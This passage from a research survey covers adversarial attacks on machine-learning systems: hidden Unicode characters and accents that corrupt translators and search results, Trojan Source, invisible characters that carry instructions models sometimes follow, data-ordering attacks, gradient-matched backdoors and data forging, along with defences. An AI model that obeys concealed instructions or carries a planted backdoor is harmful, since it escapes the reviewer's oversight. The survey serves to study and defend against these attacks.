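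The test overstates how well OCR defends against these attacks, for two reasons. The program resolved the control characters before drawing the image, and that step, rather than the OCR, stopped the reorderings and deletions. The attacks were also designed for an undefended translator, and an attacker who knows about the OCR can target it directly.

In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) used accents to attack models that process text visually. Unicode has combining marks that add an accent to the preceding letter. These marks are visible, but the researchers looked for ones that people would read past and software would not. Five marks per sentence lowered the score of an English–French translator protected by OCR from 60.9 to 24.2 on chrF, a measure like BLEU that compares runs of characters. A German–English model that reads text directly as an image fell from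 57.9 to 24.5. In a survey with 194 usable responses, between 93.3% and 97.9% of people correctly retyped the accented example sentences.

They recommend removing combining marks before drawing the image and say that this fully stops the attack. Removing them would lose meaning in Vietnamese, where "má" (mother) and "mà" (but) differ only in their accents. Unicode can also store "é" either as one character or as "e" plus a combining mark. Their filter removes only the separate mark, so an attacker could still use ready-made accented letters, although there are fewer of them to choose from. Where a service needs the accents, the researchers suggest training the model on attacked examples.

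### Search engines, source code and disclosure

Hidden characters can also affect which documents people find. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher and colleagues describe someone who builds websites promoting an unproven drug and spells its name with hidden characters. A victim who copies this spelling from a social media post into a search engine finds mainly those sites, because no others contain it.

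To test this, they put altered copies of 100 Simple English Wikipedia articles online and searched only those copies. Ordinary Google queries found none of the indexed articles altered with zero-width spaces, homoglyphs or reorderings. They did find nearly all those altered with the two joiner characters, so Google probably ignores those characters. Bing was vulnerable to every kind of change. Homoglyphs and reorderings also changed at least 93% of the sources cited by the Bing and Bard chatbots. The experiments do not show how often an attacker's pages would reach the top of an ordinary web search.

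Two years before the search-engine study appeared, the Cambridge researchers had applied reorderings to program code in an attack they called Trojan Source. Override characters inside comments and text strings can make code look harmless to a human reviewer while the compiler, which turns the code into a working program, processes different logic. Boucher demonstrated the attack in 12 languages, including C, Java and Python. The researchers gave the affected organisations 99 days' notice before publishing in November 2021. GitHub, Visual Studio Code and the Rust compiler, among others, added warnings or made the hidden characters visible. Oracle, which maintains Java, closed the report as "Not a Bug". The Unicode Consortium announced a working group on the problem in January 2022.

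A search of more than a billion code submissions on GitHub found 7,444 with suspicious control characters, but 98.8% of the results were false alarms. Many probably came from software tools that insert the characters incorrectly.

The response from machine-learning companies was much weaker. Boucher reports that virtually nothing had changed more than two years after the group told them about "Bad Characters". The exception was Google Translate, which appeared to resist homoglyphs and invisible characters but not reorderings. Boucher suggests several reasons: retraining a large model costs money, data scientists are less used to shipping urgent fixes than people who build operating systems, and security and machine-learning teams can each leave the problem to the other. The press also paid more attention to Trojan Source. The cost of retraining is the least convincing reason, since cleaning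 the input doesn't require retraining.

### How newer models handle hidden characters

Newer tokenisers still pass most of these characters on. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) compares several and finds that only one ignored any invisible characters, and that one ignored only six. The main change is in what models can do with the text afterwards.

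Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted invisible characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark of school maths problems, a far heavier attack than the five injections used in 2021. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5% with one invisible character each time, and to 70.6% with three. Qwen3-30B fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one and to 2.2% with three. Llama models failed almost completely.

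Most of the drop in scores comes from the extra characters themselves rather than from splitting words. When the researchers split the problems into single letters without adding anything, the larger Qwen3-32B still scored 93.0%, compared with 95.6% normally. Telling a model to remove the extra characters helps. With one invisible character after each visible one, that instruction raised Qwen3-30B's score from 57.5% to 72.8%.

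Homoglyphs show a similar pattern. According to *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), popular models recognise many of these lookalike characters and restore the originals, but still fail on some, including a version of the digit 7 that people read easily.

In 2021, hidden characters acted as noise that corrupted a model's input, but a more capable model may be able to read them as a message, which creates a different risk. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) hid instructions in invisible characters within ordinary-looking text and collected 8,308 responses from five models made by two companies. The models sometimes followed the hidden instructions, and did so much more often when they could use software tools or when the visible text explained how to decode the message. A person who approves a document before giving it to such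 a model can't see these instructions, but the model may follow them.

Cleaning the input addresses both this risk and the older one. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with a cleaned version, recording what the cleaning removed and raising an alert when the two differ. It also advises showing invisible characters in any code a model writes, much as GitHub and Visual Studio Code began doing after Trojan Source for characters that reorder text.

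## Changing what a model learns by reordering its training data

Data-ordering attacks interfere with a model's training, unlike sponge examples and hidden characters, which affect a finished model. The purest form of the attack changes only the order of the training data, using every genuine item exactly once with its correct label.

### Why the order matters

Suppose an epoch starts from parameters θ₁. Shumailov and colleagues write the parameters at the end of the epoch as

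θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σ_{k<j} ∇²Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇Lₖ(θ₁) + higher-order terms

Only the second sum depends on the order of the batches, because it multiplies the gradient of each batch k by the second derivative ∇² of every batch j that comes after it. The second derivative measures how fast a batch's gradient changes as the parameters move. Early batches move the parameters, so later batches give different gradients than they would have at θ₁.

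For example, a model might have one parameter, θ, that starts at 0, a learning rate η of 0.1, and two batches with losses ½(θ+1)² and ½(θ−1)². The average of the two losses is lowest at θ = 0, where their gradients, 1 and −1, cancel. But a step on the first loss moves θ to −0.1. The second gradient is then −1.1, so the next step moves θ to 0.01. The reverse order ends at −0.01. For the first order, the order-dependent term is also η² × 1 × 1 = 0.01.

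The differences can accumulate over many steps. Fifty steps on the first loss bring θ close to −1, and fifty on the second then take it to about 0.99. Alternating the same hundred steps leaves θ near 0.05, much closer to the joint optimum of 0.

The formula is accurate only if the parameters move little during an epoch. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a batch size of 32 gives about 1,560 updates per epoch, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the higher-order terms can be larger than the one shown. The formula shows why order matters, but it can't be used to predict how much an attack will reduce accuracy.

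### How the attacker chooses an order

During the first epoch, the attacker passes the data to the model unchanged, records it and trains the surrogate on it. From the second epoch onward, the attacker ranks the recorded data by the surrogate's loss and delivers it in a harmful order, while continuing to train the surrogate.

Maximising the order-dependent term directly would take too much computation. The loss is a cheap substitute, because items that a model gets badly wrong usually have large gradients. Shumailov and colleagues tested four orders. If six items have losses ranked from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest), the orders are:

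| Policy | Order |
|---|---|
| Low to high | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| High to low | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Oscillating inward | 6, 1, 5, 2, 4, 3 |
| Oscillating outward | 4, 3, 5, 2, 6, 1 |

The attacker can apply these policies in two ways. Reordering keeps each batch intact and changes only when it arrives. Reshuffling moves individual items between batches, so a batch might contain only the hardest images. In both cases the model still trains on every item once per epoch. A third technique, replacement, lets the attacker repeat some items and leave others out.

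Reshuffling should do more damage than reordering, because a random batch averages out the differences between its items. Averaging 32 independent gradients reduces their standard deviation by a factor of about 5.7, and sorting the items first avoids much of this reduction. In an appendix, Shumailov and colleagues study a model with one parameter and normally distributed batch gradients. Sorting from high to low is guaranteed to raise the expected order-dependent term if

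σ/μ ≥ √π (M/m − 1)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gradients, and m and M are the smallest and largest second derivatives. If the second derivatives differ by at most 10%, σ has to be at least 18% of μ. If they differ by a factor of two, it has to be 177%. Reshuffling raises σ and leaves μ unchanged, which makes the condition easier to meet.

### What happened to accuracy

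Shumailov and colleagues attacked two image classifiers, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10. They also attacked a small text classifier on AGNews, a set of news articles sorted by topic. The surrogates were much weaker than these models. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for a batch size of 32, and each range covers the four policies.

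| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Reordering, recorded data | 78.2–79.7 | 51.5–54.0 | 90.4–91.8 |
| Reordering, data resampled every epoch | 89.4–90.3 | 72.4–74.9 | 90.1–91.0 |
| Reshuffling, recorded data | 26.1–31.0 | 18.0–31.4 | 56.5–89.2 |
| Reshuffling, data resampled every epoch | 10.6–35.2 | 56.6–62.4 | 49.7–88.5 |

The reshuffling figures for CIFAR-10 understate the damage because they come from each model's best epoch. In the runs on recorded data, that was the first epoch, before the attack began. After it began, accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

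The effect of reordering is less certain. When the attacker replays recorded batches, the random crops and rotations that normally vary the images between epochs stay fixed too. The attacked CIFAR-10 models scored over 99% on the training images, compared with 95.5% for the normal model, which suggests they had memorised those images. With resampled data, reordering lowered test accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. Most of the original drop of 11 to 12 points therefore probably came from repeating the same batches rather than from their order. Replaying the recorded batches in random order would test this, but the tables include no such run.

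Reordering made no clear difference on AGNews. The results come from single runs, and accuracy on the language task had a standard deviation of up to 15%.

A short attack can also have lasting effects. In another experiment on CIFAR-10, Shumailov and colleagues reordered the data only in epoch 10 and used random order before and after it. The most damaging order put a single class in each batch, which undid much of the model's progress and did damage that lasted more than 90 epochs. Even reordering whole batches from low to high loss in that epoch left accuracy 3% lower at epoch 100.

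These results depend on the learning rate. The main CIFAR-10 runs used Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each parameter, with a learning rate of 0.1 instead of the usual default of 0.001. After trying rates from 0.001 to 0.1, Shumailov and colleagues concluded that the attacks work well if the rate is high enough and the surrogate keeps learning. They found a similar pattern when fitting a straight line to points near y = 2x + 17. With the points sorted by error, the line's two parameters oscillated around the right values without settling, and a tenfold increase in the learning rate made the oscillations much larger. When they used batches of four points and reordered only the batches, the fit converged.

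A later attack that only reorders the training data had a much smaller effect. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, tried to push a network's activations below zero, where ReLU blocks the gradient and units may stop learning. They assumed full access to the model and chose which images of handwritten digits to train it on first. Putting 100 chosen images ahead of the other 59,900 lowered accuracy after five epochs from 95.9% to 95.0%. Each figure comes from one run, and putting 50 chosen images first lowered accuracy less than putting 20 first, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

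### What the theory of SGD allows

Mathematical results on SGD limit what reordering alone can do. Mohtashami, Stich and Jaggi (2022), in *Characterizing & Finding Good Data Orderings for Fast Convergence*, score a data order by the running total of the differences between each batch's gradient and the full gradient. In their worked example, which has 50 copies of each of two losses, the total reaches 50 in size if all the copies of one loss come first, but never exceeds 1 if the two losses alternate. The square of this total, multiplied by the square of the learning rate, appears in their upper bound on how far training remains from a point where the full gradient is zero.

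If every item appears once per epoch, the differences cancel by the end of the epoch. A bad order can then slow training, but with small enough steps the model still approaches a point with zero gradient. If the worked example repeats its bad order every epoch, with fifty steps on one loss and then fifty on the other, the parameter ends each epoch near 0.99 with a learning rate of 0.1, near 0.25 with 0.01, and near 0.025 with 0.001.

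Koloskova, Doikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Convergence of Incremental Gradient for Non-Convex Smooth Functions*, use the same two losses as an example and prove guarantees that allow larger steps. They also consider the case where some data never appear. A model trained only on the first loss settles at −1, and lowering the learning rate, however far, will not bring it to 0. Replacing data is therefore a fundamentally stronger attack than reordering or reshuffling it.

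The order of the training data can change the value a model converges to without changing how fast it converges. The attack is therefore compatible with *Ordering for Non-Replacement SGD* (2023), which concludes that all orders converge at the same rate when the learning rate is constant. In the worked example, both orders shrink the distance to their final value by the same factor in each epoch, but one converges to 0.99 and the other to 0.05.

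These theorems concern the loss on the training data, so they do not rule out the collapse in test accuracy. A model can fit its training data well and still fail on new images. Reordering can also help training. Mohtashami and colleagues searched for good orders and, in some CIFAR-10 experiments, improved accuracy by more than 14% over random reshuffling.

### Backdoors made from genuine data

Replacement also lets an attacker teach the model a specific response to a trigger. BadNets does this by adding images with the trigger to the training data. Here, the attacker computes the gradient that such images would have produced, then looks for genuine images whose combined gradient is similar. Training on these genuine images changes the model's parameters in almost the same way, although none of them contains the trigger.

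This works because an update depends only on the batch's average gradient. Suppose a model with one parameter has the loss ½(θ − x)² for each data point x, and θ = 0. A forbidden data point of 7 would give a gradient of −7, and a batch containing the genuine points 6 and 8 gives the same average gradient. But if all the genuine points lie between 2 and 8, no batch of them can match the gradient of a point at 20.

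The attacker has to match the gradient for all of a neural network's millions of parameters at once. Shumailov and colleagues prove that random sampling will eventually find a close match if the genuine gradients vary in every direction. A network with more parameters than training items can't meet this condition, because the gradients of n items can vary in at most n − 1 directions. The proof therefore doesn't cover the large image models they tested, and the evidence that a rough match is enough comes from their experiments.

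For each malicious batch, they sampled 300 candidate batches and used the one with the closest gradient. They attacked a VGG16 model that had been trained normally on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's label, using each attack's best result across three batch sizes. The ± figures are standard deviations across target labels.

| Training data | Flag-like trigger | Nine white lines |
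|---|---|---|
| Genuine images, white-box | 91% ± 13 | 34% ± 7 |
| Genuine images, black-box | 68% ± 19 | 18% ± 4 |

Normal training gave about 10%, or chance, and training on altered images gave over 99%. The flag-like trigger therefore worked well, while the black-box attack with white lines did barely better than chance. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed close to normal, so a standard test would probably not reveal the backdoor. Most models learned it after three to five malicious batches.

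Both triggers affect 30% of the image, which makes them much easier to notice than a small sticker. Shumailov and colleagues say that the attack controls the model's decision when the model is making a mistake anyway, on inputs far from its training data. The attack also selects and repeats data, so it does more than reorder it.

The method also works on text, but less reliably. With 50 commas as the trigger and a batch size of 32, the small news classifier gave the chosen label 69% of the time in the white-box setting and 58% in the black-box setting, compared with 16% after normal training. With a batch size of 128, both attacks succeeded about 5% of the time or less.

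### Can one dataset stand in for another?

Gradient matching could also help someone lie about how they trained a model. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi and colleagues (2021) showed that batches from two datasets can produce nearly identical updates. In what researchers call data forging, a company could train on private data, then show an auditor a record that lists permitted data instead.

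In practice, the forgeries are not very accurate. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the rounding differences that arise when someone repeats a training step on the same data. At standard precision and on the same hardware, these were no larger than about one millionth. Replacing every item in a batch produced parameter errors at least 10,000 times the largest rounding difference. Replacing one item in a large batch sometimes brought the error within a factor of ten of that difference. An auditor who knows the normal rounding error can therefore detect existing forgeries, although setting the detection threshold is harder without the original hardware.

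According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta and colleagues proved that existing methods cannot produce an exact forgery. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) reaches a related result for linear regression, where the data points that reproduce a given non-zero gradient form a set of measure zero. A point drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost certainly not be one of them.

None of this rules out the backdoor attack. A forger has to match an update to within rounding error, while a backdoor attacker only needs to push the parameters in roughly the right direction a few times. An auditor who replayed a backdoored training run would find that the recorded batches did produce the recorded parameters. To detect the attack, the auditor would also have to check how those batches were chosen.

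### Checking where the order came from

In *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data*, Andrew Gelman questions whether the threat model makes sense, since someone who can reorder data can probably change it too. This is a fair objection to many versions of the attack. But a defender can detect altered data by comparing it with the original, whereas few people keep a record of the order.

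Some attackers may also have access only to the order of the training data. One commenter on Gelman's post imagines a harmless-looking software change that fixes the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, supposedly to make training reproducible. This attacker would be far weaker than the one in the experiments, because they could choose only among randomly generated orders. The chance that a random batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images contains only one class is about 1 in 10³¹, so searching through seeds would not find an epoch of such batches.

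An unpredictable seed would stop this attack, but not malicious code that changes the order after the sampler has chosen it. A stronger defence is to commit to the order in advance. The developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset, then draw a seed that nobody could have predicted and use it to determine every batch. An auditor could later recompute the order and compare it with a log of the items that reached the model. The log has to come from the training step itself, because a compromised disk or data loader could log the correct order while delivering a different one. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving that a model has forgotten certain data without revealing the data, also protects against sampling controlled by an attacker.

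Monitoring accuracy and average pixel values from batch to batch, as another commenter suggests, would quickly expose batches sorted by class and probably many sorted by loss. It would work less well against reordering, where each batch is an ordinary random sample. Backdoor batches may look normal too, but if every item should appear once per epoch, counting repeated and missing items would reveal them. Shumailov and colleagues argue that simple countermeasures are difficult when the attacker uses each item exactly once, but they don't test any.

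Standard tests of randomness may not be enough either. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) describes an attack on randomised smoothing, a technique that adds random noise to an input many times to estimate how far someone could change the input without changing the model's answer. By altering a widely used random number generator, the attack made the technique overstate this safe distance by up to 81 times. In the setting that produced this maximum, the estimate more than doubled for 18% of images and fell for 24%. The altered generator still passed the tests that NIST recommends for cryptography. The study didn't test data ordering.

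### Large language models

There appears to be no published test of a data-ordering attack on a large language model. The original attack would need changes, because it uses the first epoch to record the data and developers usually train these models for only a few epochs. An attacker with access to the stored data could instead rank it before training starts.

*Fresh in memory* (2025) reports experiments in which training order left a trace in language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models' internal activations encoded when they had learned a piece of information. This trace survived long further training on shuffled data, and after fine-tuning the models could report with 80% accuracy when they had learned something. *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to predict a model's performance under different training orders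 without retraining it for each one. The method is meant for designing better training schedules, but an attacker could use the same predictions to look for harmful ones.
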